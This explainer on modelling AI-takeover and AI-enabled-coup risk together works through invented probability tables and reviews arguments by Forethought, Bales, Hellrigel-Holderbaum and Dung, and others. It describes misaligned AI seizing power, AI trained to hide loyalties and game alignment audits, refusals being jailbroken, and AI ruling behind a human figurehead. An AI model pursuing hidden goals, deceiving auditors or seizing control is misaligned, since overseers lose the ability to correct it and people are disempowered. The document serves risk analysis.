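# Joint quantitative models of AI misalignment and power concentration risk

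## The two risks and why they might need one model

Advanced AI could leave most people without power in two ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend gain lasting control over human affairs. In a human takeover, the AI systems mostly follow orders, and one person or a small group uses them to seize lasting, unaccountable power. Researchers call a human takeover that stays within one country an AI-enabled coup. Most people who study these risks consider only one of them. A joint model includes both in a single calculation, along with their shared causes and the measures that affect both.

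### AI takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "AI takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. He distinguishes this from a group of humans using AI to seize power, and from a slower process in which AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or steer. He deliberately defines power loosely, as whatever helps many kinds of agents reach many kinds of goals, such as money or computing technology.

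The worry about AI takeover starts from the expectation that developers will probably build some AI systems that choose actions because those actions promote a goal. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so such a system has a reason to acquire them. Nobody yet has a dependable way to give a highly capable system the goals its developers want, so the most capable systems would have unintended goals and seek power to pursue them. This is misalignment in the sense that matters for takeover, though elsewhere the word often covers any gap between what developers want and what a system does. Bales thinks the argument deserves serious attention but is far from decisive, and guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

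Loss of control is a related term, common in models of races between AI developers. It means that AI systems operate outside any human's control, with no clear way to regain it. A system could escape control in this sense without going on to run the world.

### Human takeover

Rulers have always needed other people, and soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall and workers can strike. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to outperform top human experts could remove this check. They name three risk factors. Singular loyalty means the AI systems replacing soldiers, officials or staff obey one leader. Secret loyalty means someone has built AI systems to serve a hidden master while appearing to serve everybody else. Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most powerful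 capabilities in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber offence.

Each of these leads towards concentrated access, where a small group has unchecked control of the most capable AI systems. The group would not need a whole army to seize power. Sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, as Hadshar notes in the 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration*. Small forces have succeeded when other units did not intervene, and capable AI could help plotters keep those units from intervening.

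Power concentration is the broader condition in which a small group holds most real control over political and economic decisions, whether it seized that control or gained it gradually. A coup would not necessarily produce this, because no single government today makes all the important decisions. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call power concentration extreme only if AI enables a few actors to acquire power, those actors use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

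An AI takeover and a human takeover differ in who makes the decisions afterwards. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity as a whole losing its influence over the direction of civilisation. Rule by a single dictator does not count because a human is still deciding, though the difference may be small for everyone else.

### Two threat models with the same first step

When Davidson announced the coup report, he presented two bare-bones threat models side by side. A later post on the forum LessWrong by a different writer, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, repeats them. They are as follows.

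| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Step 1 is the same event in both columns. Whatever makes superhuman AI more likely, or brings it sooner, feeds both risks at once.

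The entries at step 2 can also be true together, since a small group may control AI systems that have hidden goals of their own. Forethought's report considers plotters who attempt a coup without realizing that they have failed to align their AI. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power for themselves. The plotters would be less likely to try if the misalignment were obvious. One history could therefore include a human takeover and end in an AI takeover, so modelers have to decide in advance which of the two to count.

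The comparison does not account for differences in starting position. According to the report, coups would come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, who start with offices, budgets and legal authority. A misaligned system would start with whatever access its operators had given it. The third step may therefore be easier in one column than in the other, even with equally capable AI.

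### Seizure and drift

Both of Davidson's columns describe a grab for power. Hadshar's larger grid sorts scenarios by whether AIs or humans end up with concentrated power, and by whether they sought that power or it emerged without anyone planning it. Each of the four cells here contains an example.

| | AIs end up with power | Humans end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| By power-seeking | Misaligned AI systems take over | A small group stages an AI-enabled coup |
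| By drift | People hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until human influence is gone | Automation enriches a few owners until existing institutions no longer constrain them |

Researchers usually call the drift towards AI systems "gradual disempowerment". Companies and governments would replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, even if no AI system plotted to bring this about.

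Hadshar considers the grid's boundaries blurry and expects most real scenarios to contain elements of every category. She also warns against reading "power-seeking" as "sudden". A leader can deliberately dismantle a democracy over many years, and drift could be quick if, say, extremely persuasive AI wrecked public reasoning. She doesn't much like the grid as a general frame, partly because AI systems might end up with power without concentrating it, if many of them shared it and no humans did.

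Most quantitative work covers only the power-seeking row. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), an early attempt to put a number on the danger, is limited to that row, as its title indicates. The drift row is harder to quantify because it has no single event to forecast. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, which is still missing even for military systems alone. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar argued that gradual dynamics may matter as much as deliberate power grabs. Adding the two takeover probabilities leaves those dynamics out.

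### Speed, lead and decisive advantage

For the power-seeking row, a good deal depends on how quickly AI improves and on who is ahead while it does.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond human ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI and sorts takeoffs into slow, moderate and fast. Sources use these labels differently. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or longer, whereas the blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls a takeoff of months to years slow and reserves "fast" for hours to weeks.

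Modellers avoid some of this confusion by defining fixed start and end points. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) such as the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also starts at the Automated Coder and ends at AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, getting from one to the other takes 18 months, assuming a lab uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable and 5 percent for safety.

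Lead size is the gap in time or capability between the leading AI project and the next one. Stead and Hobbs describe several ways a lead can open. One lab or country may edge ahead, and its advantage may reinforce itself. If one lab is first to build AI that improves AI, the gap may suddenly widen. Or someone may hack the systems or seize control of them by force, which would transfer the lead immediately.

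A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Bostrom introduced the phrase in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the notion is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The closest historical analogue is the period after 1945 when only the United States had practical atomic weapons. Several hawks urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, and Eisenhower balked at the expected deaths. Because of such cases, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

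Critics doubt that AI would confer such an advantage as easily as proponents of the idea assume, because new weapons need experiments and factories as well as designs, a victim might still launch a few nuclear missiles, and secrets leak. If the advantage is possible, though, either a group of people or an AI system could hold it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes both possibilities. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch".

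### What separate treatment assumes

Studying the two takeovers separately assumes that an analyst can estimate the probability of each without considering the other, and that work on one does not affect the other. These simplifications are often reasonable. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* examines concentration by itself by supposing that AI reliably does what its operators want, though it concedes that this is a tall ask. The assumptions become a problem when someone wants to estimate the total risk or decide where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go. They can fail in three ways.

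One kind of takeover may prevent the other. Commenters on the coup report objected that a human takeover might reduce the danger of an AI takeover if it ended the race between AI developers. Others replied that a coup in one country need not end a race between countries, and that plotters would have to trust AI systems with enormous power when few humans were willing to help keep those systems in check. Either way, the probability of one takeover depends on whether the other has already happened.

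The two kinds of takeover may have common causes. If a fast takeoff gives one company a long lead, its engineers will have little time to look for hidden goals in each new system, and its executives will hold capabilities that no outsider can match or inspect. Someone who learns that takeoff will be fast should therefore raise their estimates of both risks. Competition could also increase both. According to 80,000 Hours, it tempts companies to skimp on safety and could rush armies into deploying autonomous weapons without the safeguards that would stop a coup. One risk may also lead directly to the other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the possibility that people misusing AI corrupt a training process and so cause misalignment.

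A single measure may also affect both risks, and not always in the same direction. Alignment audits, which check AI systems for hidden objectives, could expose both a system's own unintended goals and a loyalty planted by an executive. Merging all frontier development into a single project could ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give the project's leaders unrivalled power. Forethought advises governments in its report to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Stronger security at AI companies slows the spread of capabilities, which concentrates power a little, but it also makes it harder for insiders to tamper with the systems. 80,000 Hours expects the net effect to be a lower risk of power concentration. Successful alignment could also help a would-be dictator, who needs AI that obeys.

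Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat misalignment and harmful human use as distinct pathways that can interact, but warn that the interaction does not justify "collapsing them into one universal risk equation". They decline to estimate any probability. Their warning is sound against a formula that multiplies capability, autonomy and access into a single score, but weaker against a model that keeps the two takeovers as separate outcomes and adds only the links between them.

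Work of that sort is new and scattered. The philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung treat the problem as a dilemma in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), since a misaligned AI could take over and humans could misuse an aligned one, with catastrophic results either way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to model two countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. The model includes the front-runner's capability advantage, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control, which may exceed anything the winner gains. Much of the direct argument over whether preventing coups raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover has taken place in forum comment threads. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full-time, and the later LessWrong post puts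 the full-time number at perhaps a dozen.

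## Combining the probabilities: exclusive outcomes, dependence and a worked table

The smallest model that covers both kinds of takeover has two outcomes, AI takeover and human takeover, and two causes, misalignment (M) and concentrated access (K). Each cause is either present or absent, so the world can be in one of four states. For each state, the model gives a probability of each outcome.

The numbers below are invented to check arguments that may sound right in words. Suppose that misalignment has a probability of 0.30 and concentrated access a probability of 0.40. Suppose at first that they are independent, so that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of having both is then 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and the probabilities of the other three states follow in the same way.

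| State | Probability of state | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of human takeover | AI takeover, share of all histories | Human takeover, share of all histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and K | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.006 |
| M only | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.054 | 0 |
| K only | 0.28 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.084 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.126 | 0.111 |

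Each entry in the last two columns is the probability of the state multiplied by the chance of that type of takeover in that state. The columns sum to 12.6 percent for AI takeover and 11.1 percent for human takeover, so the chance of one or the other is 23.7 percent.

The table's values are guesses, but there are reasons for the pattern. The probability of AI takeover without misalignment is zero by definition. With misalignment, it doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 when a small group also has unchecked control. This increase follows an argument by Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report. He thinks that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, since the plotters would have few people to help keep the AI in check. Another participant in the discussion under Forethought's announcement of the report suggested that plotters might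 train AI to conceal its loyalties and game the alignment audits, deploy it widely without proper safeguards, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them.

Human takeover is most likely, at 0.30, when the small group's AI follows instructions. If the AI is misaligned, the probability drops to 0.05, since the systems may well keep any power they seize. The 0.05 in the bottom row covers cases where people seize power with weaker AI, or without unchecked control of the best systems. The zero for the state with only misalignment is a simplification.

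### Why the two totals add

Adding 12.6 and 11.1 gives the exact probability of either outcome. The probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability of both. Here the probability of both is zero, because each definition requires lasting control, and AI systems and a small group of people cannot both end up with it.

The outcomes are exclusive whether or not the two causes are independent. The causes occur together in 12 percent of histories, and they affect each other's consequences when they do, but each history still ends in only one way. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about a different split, between permanent losses that follow a catastrophe and those that occur without one, writing that the branches "are disjoint even when their underlying mechanisms interact".

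Adding the probabilities requires a consistent rule for sorting histories. If a coup succeeds and the plotters' own AI systems overthrow them five years later, the table counts one AI takeover, because the plotters did not keep power. A modeller could instead count whichever takeover came first. Either rule works, but a forecaster who uses one for the AI column and the other for the human column will count some histories twice. Finnveden has raised a case that is harder to classify, in which the AIs are almost certain to end up in control but keep a human leader, who believes that he or she is in charge, because a figurehead is convenient in international politics. Sorting by final control makes this an AI takeover, although it might look like a human one to everybody for years.

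In statistics, a competing risk is an event that prevents the event under study from happening. For example, a patient who has died of cancer can no longer die of heart disease. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) used two methods to estimate the chance that patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart failure would die of cardiovascular causes within five years. The Kaplan-Meier method, the standard tool for survival data, treated patients who died of something else as though they had dropped out of the study, and gave 43.0 percent. The cumulative incidence function, which counts those patients as dead, gave 36.8 percent.

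The higher figure estimates how many patients would die of cardiovascular causes if nothing else could kill them. It is too high as a forecast even if the causes of death are independent. Such estimates for every cause of death add up to more than the overall death rate, whereas cumulative incidences add up to it exactly. The 12.6 and 11.1 percent in the table are cumulative incidences.

The same study shows why a low figure doesn't always mean safety. Patients with cancer had a lower incidence of cardiac death than other patients, with a ratio of 0.82 on the measure that tracks incidence. But among patients who were still alive, the rate of cardiac death was about the same with or without cancer (a ratio of 0.96). The incidence was lower because cancer killed some patients before heart disease could.

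In the table, the probability of human takeover falls from 0.30 to 0.05 when misalignment is added to concentrated access. Part of this fall occurs because the outcomes are exclusive. AI takeover has a probability of 0.60 in that state, so if the plotters' chance of success in the remaining 40 percent of cases were still 0.30, the probability of human takeover would be 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The rest of the drop, from 0.12 to 0.05, comes from the assumption that misaligned AI is less useful to plotters even when it doesn't take over.

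### The conditioning trap

Forecasts of human takeover are often conditional, for example on no AI takeover happening. In the table, that conditional probability is 0.111 divided by 0.874, the share of histories without an AI takeover, which gives 12.7 percent. This is easy to confuse with the 11.1 percent that should be added to the 12.6 percent for AI takeover. Adding 12.7 percent instead gives a total of 25.3 percent, which is 1.6 points too high.

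The excess comes from double-counting. The 12.7 percent applies only to histories without an AI takeover, but simple addition applies it to all histories, including the 12.6 percent in which AI systems have already taken over. This adds an extra 0.126 × 0.127 = 0.016. The correct total is 0.126 + 0.874 × 0.127 = 0.237, where 0.874 is the probability of no AI takeover.

The error is larger under a stronger condition that sets misalignment aside entirely, as the LessWrong post on extreme power concentration does. The chance of a human takeover in the table is then 15.0 percent. Adding this to 12.6 percent gives 27.6 percent, nearly four points over the true total.

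The trap matters more when an AI takeover is more likely. Conditioning on no AI takeover multiplies the probability of human takeover by 1/(1 − P(AI takeover)), which is about 1.14 here. For someone who puts AI takeover at 50 percent, the factor is 2, so their unconditional estimate of human takeover is half their conditional one. Two forecasters who seem to disagree about coups may therefore differ only because one gives a conditional probability and the other an unconditional one.

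An analyst may also make the opposite mistake of treating the takeovers as independent events that could both happen, and multiply the chances of avoiding each. With the table's totals this gives 1 − 0.874 × 0.889, or 22.3 percent, which is too low because it subtracts an overlap that does not exist. The multiplication is correct if the second factor is the chance of avoiding a human takeover given that no AI takeover occurs.

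Conditional probabilities can also mislead about whether a measure helped. A measure that mostly prevents recoverable catastrophes would lower the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss after a catastrophe, because the remaining catastrophes are harder to recover from, even though the overall risk falls. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend comparing the joint probability that a catastrophe and permanent loss both happen.

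### Effects that do not add

What does fail to add is the benefit of reducing each cause. The total risk in the table follows a short formula:

P(any takeover) = 0.05 + 0.25 × P(M) + 0.25 × P(K) + 0.10 × P(M and K)

The 0.05 is the risk when neither cause is present. Either cause alone raises the risk to 0.30, so each has a coefficient of 0.25. When both are present the risk is 0.65, which is 0.10 more than the separate increases would produce. Statisticians call the extra 0.10 the interaction between M and K.

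Eliminating misalignment alone would lower the total risk from 23.7 to 15.0 percent, a reduction of 8.7 points. Eliminating concentrated access alone would lower it to 12.5 percent, a reduction of 11.2 points. These reductions sum to 19.9 points, but eliminating both causes would leave a risk of 5 percent, a reduction of 18.7 points. The 1.2-point difference comes from takeovers that need both causes at once. Removing either cause prevents them, so adding the separate reductions counts these takeovers twice.

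The error can go in the other direction. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) examine several independent disasters, any one of which would be fatal. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the separate survival chances. If those chances are 4 and 40 percent, raising the first to 9 percent improves overall survival more than raising the second to 80 percent, because 9 × 40 is more than 4 × 80. Doing both would lift overall survival from 1.6 to 7.2 percent, a gain of 5.6 points, whereas the separate gains sum to only 3.6 points. Each measure makes the other more valuable in this example, while in the table each makes the other slightly less valuable.

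People have trouble with this structure. Elga and colleagues asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters to minimize the chance that any of them happened. On average, participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal and put too little into the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They did respond correctly to how much difference the money could make. The mistake matters little when risks are as low as those in the table, where the correction is only 1.2 points out of 19.9, but it grows as the risks do.

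### When the causes go together

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that this assumption is rarely justified. The paper gives the example of an AI model that is good at writing malware, which is probably also good at helping the malware evade detection.

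Misalignment and concentrated access could be linked for several reasons. One participant in the discussion of the coup report argued that a world in which someone could stage a coup in the United States has already failed to take feasible precautions that almost everyone wanted, such as security against tampering and alignment audits, and would expect such a world to have neglected basic alignment work too. Misaligned AI could also make concentrated access more likely by offering ambitious people more power in order to gain influence itself. In the other direction, plotters who train AI to deceive auditors might end up with AI that deceives them.

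The dependence could also be negative, for example if a single centralised project concentrated access but made misalignment less likely by easing the race. Even the sign of the dependence is therefore open to dispute.

In the positive case, the probability of misalignment given concentrated access is 0.40 instead of 0.30, while the overall probability of misalignment stays at 0.30. The probability of misalignment without concentrated access must therefore drop to about 0.23. The chances of takeover within each state are the same as before.

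| State | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated | AI takeover if correlated | Human takeover if correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and K | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.096 | 0.008 |
| M only | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.042 | 0 |
| K only | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.072 |
| Neither | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.023 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.138 | 0.103 |

The probability of AI takeover rises from 12.6 to 13.8 percent, and that of human takeover falls from 11.1 to 10.3 percent. The total rises only slightly, from 23.7 to 24.1 percent.

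P(M) and P(K) have not changed, so only the last term in the formula for the total changes, 0.10 × P(M and K). The probability of both causes has risen from 0.12 to 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance between M and K, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. The total therefore changes by the covariance times the interaction, 0.04 × 0.10, which is 0.4 percentage points.

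The interaction is larger for each type of takeover than for the total. For AI takeover it is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0 + 0 = 0.30, because AI takeover is much more likely with both causes than with misalignment alone. For human takeover it is 0.05 − 0 − 0.30 + 0.05 = −0.20, because misalignment reduces the plotters' chances. Multiplying by 0.04 gives a rise of 1.2 percentage points in AI takeover and a fall of 0.8 in human takeover. The total therefore rises by only 0.4 points, and the main effect is a shift from human to AI takeover.

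At one extreme of dependence, if misalignment never occurred without concentrated access, the chance of AI takeover would be 18.0 percent and the chance of human takeover 7.5 percent. At the other extreme, if the two causes never occurred together, the figures would be 9.0 and 13.5 percent. The chance of an AI takeover can therefore double depending on a correlation that nobody knows, while the total stays between 22.5 and 25.5 percent. Readers can ignore the dependence if they only want to estimate the total risk, but not if they are deciding which kind of takeover to work on.

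This stability depends on the invented entries, mainly the 0.05 chance of a human takeover when both causes are present. That entry assumes that misalignment hinders plotters. If it did not, and the chance were 0.30, the interaction for the total would be 0.35, and the same correlation would add 1.4 percentage points to the total instead of 0.4. How robust the total is to dependence is therefore determined by whether misaligned AI would actually hinder coups.

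Holding P(M) fixed also matters. If an analyst raises the probability of misalignment in the concentrated-access states to 0.40 without lowering it elsewhere, the overall probability of misalignment rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The total is then 25.1 percent, but most of the increase comes from the extra misalignment and very little from the correlation.

In the correlated table, both sides of a disagreement in the discussion thread are right. Finnveden argued that a successful coup would be good news about alignment, since the AIs would have had the chance to keep power and would have handed it back. The reply, given above, was that a world open to coups has probably neglected alignment. Learning that a small group has unchecked control raises the probability of misalignment from 30 to 40 percent, because it is evidence that the world has been careless. Learning that a lasting human takeover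 has happened lowers it to about 8 percent, because it is evidence that the AI did not keep power when it could have. Finnveden's inference holds only if the human rule lasts, and the respondent pointed out that misaligned AI might go on using human rulers for some time after a coup.

More causes would make the model more realistic but much harder to fill in. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten have forty-five, and that modelling the links can add new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. The table already needs eleven numbers: three for how often M and K occur and eight for the chances of takeover. A third yes-or-no cause would raise this to twenty-three.

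### Expected loss

Adding the two probabilities treats the two takeovers as equally bad. To relax this, let w be the severity weight, which is how bad a human takeover is when an AI takeover counts as 1. Then

expected loss = P(AI takeover) + w × P(human takeover)

With w = 1, the expected loss equals the total probability. The weight is an average over the people who would seize power, who may not be much like people in general. It could exceed 1, as the title of Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests.

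The probabilities in the formula must be unconditional. Using the 12.7 percent from the conditioning trap would overstate the human part of the loss by a seventh, whatever w is.

| Severity weight w | Expected loss if M and K are independent | Expected loss if M and K are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.241 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.344 |

The correlation between misalignment and concentrated access hardly changed the total, but it has more effect on the expected loss. At w = 0.1 it raises the loss by about 8 percent, because it replaces some human takeovers with AI takeovers, which count ten times as much. The two columns are equal at w = 1.5, where 1.2 extra points of AI takeover exactly offset 0.8 fewer points of human takeover. The correlation raises the loss below that value and lowers it above, though only slightly at w = 2.

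## Alignment lowers one risk and can raise the other

In the worked table, the probability of misalignment is 0.30. Alignment research tries to lower that probability by making AI systems pursue the goals people intended. This could raise the risk of a power grab, because in the table a small group with unchecked control of the best AI is most likely to seize power, with a probability of 0.30, when that AI follows orders.

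### The dilemma

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present the problem as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Their argument has five steps.

1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. A misaligned AGI would probably try to disempower people to further its own goals, and by step 1 it could.
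3. An aligned AGI pursues its operators' goals, whatever they are. By step 1, the operators could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Some operators would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that probably nobody can be trusted with so much power.
5. Whoever builds AGI builds either an aligned or a misaligned one, so there is a risk of catastrophe either way.

A further assumption links the two risks. Anyone planning a coup through AI needs AI that obeys, at least up to a point, because seizing and holding a country takes a long series of actions that nobody can carry out with systems that keep pursuing something else.

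The argument that alignment can raise the risk of power concentration goes back to the philosopher Simon Friederich, who pointed out in 2023 that a completely aligned system, by definition, tries to do what its operators want. Operators with a near-monopoly on such systems might hold more power than any existing technology gives, including nuclear weapons. Friederich thought misalignment was mainly a transitional danger that would nearly disappear once developers knew how to build aligned systems. He thought obedient AI would remain dangerous for as long as it existed, because benevolent operators may change their minds or lose their positions to someone worse.

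The worked table does not include time, so it does not capture this difference. If the 0.30 chance of a human takeover applied to each decade of concentrated access instead of only once, the cumulative chance would be 0.51 after two decades.

### Objections and replies

Sharadin argues that a misaligned AGI might not try to take over, because the right comparison is between extreme and moderate amounts of power. Extreme power may add little to a system's chance of reaching its goal, a specialised method may work better, and trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior system. They add that developers have reasons to build AI with open-ended goals, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight", and that more power keeps being useful for such goals. A better method also doesn't rule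 out power-seeking, because a system that can do many things at once could do both, just as people who know that water matters most for staying alive still look after the rest of their health.

The other objection is that training might leave AGI with no overall goal, only competing habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is too useful for a highly capable system to lack, and that a system that plans would notice the value of power. Even without planning, training keeps the habits that work, and grabbing power could be one of them.

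These replies show that dangerous power-seeking is credible, which is all that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim. They also concede that some misaligned systems, such as those with closed-ended goals or those that run on habits, may be much less dangerous than others. In the worked table, a system is misaligned only if it seeks power, so research that produced these less dangerous systems would lower P(M) without making AI any more obedient.

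Friederich's argument from the definition of alignment depends on whom the AI is aligned with, so it doesn't hold for every kind of alignment. An AI that serves one group leaves everyone else exposed to harm, but one that serves every being whose interests matter morally has no outsiders to harm.

Alignment can also be partial. A system might share human goals closely enough not to take over, yet not follow instructions reliably enough to carry out a long plot. A worse possibility is alignment that is too weak to prevent an AI takeover but good enough for a single catastrophic act of misuse.

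Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals now but may not follow when those goals change, whereas a dynamically aligned system keeps up with them indefinitely. Plotters would prefer dynamic alignment because plans change and static alignment can turn into misalignment over time.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a tradeoff between the two risks, though they conclude that the dilemma is not logically necessary. They expect the size of the tradeoff to depend on the methods developers use and on who controls the systems.

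### Which techniques could help plotters

Their assessment of a technique depends on how precisely it lets someone steer an AI system and on who can use it.

| Technique | How it works | Who could exploit it | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Finds patterns inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them | Whoever can reach the network's internals, usually only the developer | Raises it, since the method can also make a model less honest |
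| Learning from feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people, or another AI, prefer | Whoever can retrain the model | Raises it, since the method makes a model useful to bad users and can overwrite good goals |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction from people | Whoever gains the power to correct it | Can raise it, since correction can redirect the system to any end |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route | Need not raise it |
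| AI control | Keeps a system safe even if it is trying to subvert its overseers | No direct route given | Promising, though hard to do without other drawbacks |

Learning from feedback includes the standard method of training on human ratings and constitutional AI, in which another AI model supplies the feedback. The paper that introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method would make harmful systems easier to train.

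Developers also use these methods to make models refuse dangerous requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but think the refusals are fragile, because users keep finding prompts that get around them and a little retraining can remove them cheaply. People trying to misuse a model have no reason to train away its helpfulness, since that is what makes it worth misusing.

They worry more about designers than about users, because designers can apply every technique in the table, and a government or an employer might force them to. An AGI with the goal of resisting misuse might defend itself, but few customers want an assistant that refuses their instructions, and corrigibility research aims to build systems that people can redirect. Making AI less agentic probably makes misalignment less dangerous, but it also removes the chance that the system would resist misuse.

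They propose a programme of "worst-case AI safety" to look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over what AI does. Robustness is their best current candidate, although nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals. Their evidence covers only a few techniques and comes mostly from language models more than a year old, so the table is better read as a list of mechanisms than as a measurement of risk.

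### Social factors

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write that most social measures seem to avoid the tradeoff. Slowing the most dangerous kinds of development, easing races between companies or states, and making developers liable for harm should each lower at least one risk without raising the other. They call such measures "uniform improvements" and would therefore give governance more weight relative to narrow technical work.

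Public funding for alignment research carries any tradeoff that the techniques it funds have. Releasing the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets more people misuse it and makes it harder to keep aligned. But it also lets outside researchers study the model and prevents a few companies from having the technology to themselves.

Society probably has more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Existing institutions cannot contain a sufficiently powerful system with hostile goals once it is loose, whereas a human plot depends on who has access, what else they control and who is watching them. A gradual AI takeover would also depend on institutions. Companies have an incentive against caution here, since customers pay more for AI that does what they ask. These judgements aren't based on measurements, but they give a reason to expect policy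 to affect P(K) even where it doesn't affect P(M).

### Obedience, law and values

So far "aligned" has mostly meant obedient to an operator, which is the kind of alignment that helps a coup. AI systems could instead follow the law, or some broad set of values, and refuse an operator who asked them to violate either. Forethought's coup report recommends that developers' model specs, the documents that describe how their models should behave, forbid helping with coups and require AI systems to follow the law. It also recommends that AI used for AI research refuse to build in secret loyalties.

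Having AI systems follow the law has its own problems. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan pointed out that the law is often unclear. The US Constitution, for example, provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force. He also noted that the United States exists because colonists broke British law. Davidson agreed that AI systems loyal to today's law might lock in too much, and that a country that automates its army will have decided in advance, perhaps without noticing, which side the army takes in a constitutional crisis. He suggested that AI systems might act as they predict Supreme Court judges would rule in good faith.

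The law may also favor the plotters. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal in the United States today to program military robots to obey the head of state. In a gradual coup, the leader changes the rules along the way, and AI that follows rules whether or not they are legitimate would enforce the new ones. In one example from *Blind Refusal* (2026), a volunteer who leaves water in the desert for refugees asks for help disabling a truck's tracking device because a new law has made the work a crime. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refused. A cautious developer might want models to refuse such requests, but models that did so under a dictator's laws would make resistance harder.

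Friederich's own proposal moves further from obedience, to AI that is not aligned with any operator. He compares it to a university system or a constitutional court, institutions whose own norms help them resist capture by powerful people. People would live alongside these AI systems and accommodate some of their preferences.

In the online discussion of the coup report, one participant objected that aligning AI with values may be irreversible, because nobody could change the values if they turned out to be terrible or the developers implemented them badly. The participant argued that obedient AI at least allows for correction. They also expected AI with its own values to begin by taking over, since it could not otherwise enforce them in a world where many people disagreed. Such a takeover would fit neither column of the worked table, because the AI would be pursuing the goals its developers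 intended.

Another participant replied that the difference between training an AI to refuse and giving it values is a matter of degree. Developers already train models not to help build bombs, and training them not to help with a coup extends the same idea. But as AI becomes more capable and has to recognise subtler attempts at misuse, this training increasingly amounts to giving the system values, and at some point the objection about irreversibility would apply to refusal training too.

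### The gain from alignment in the worked table

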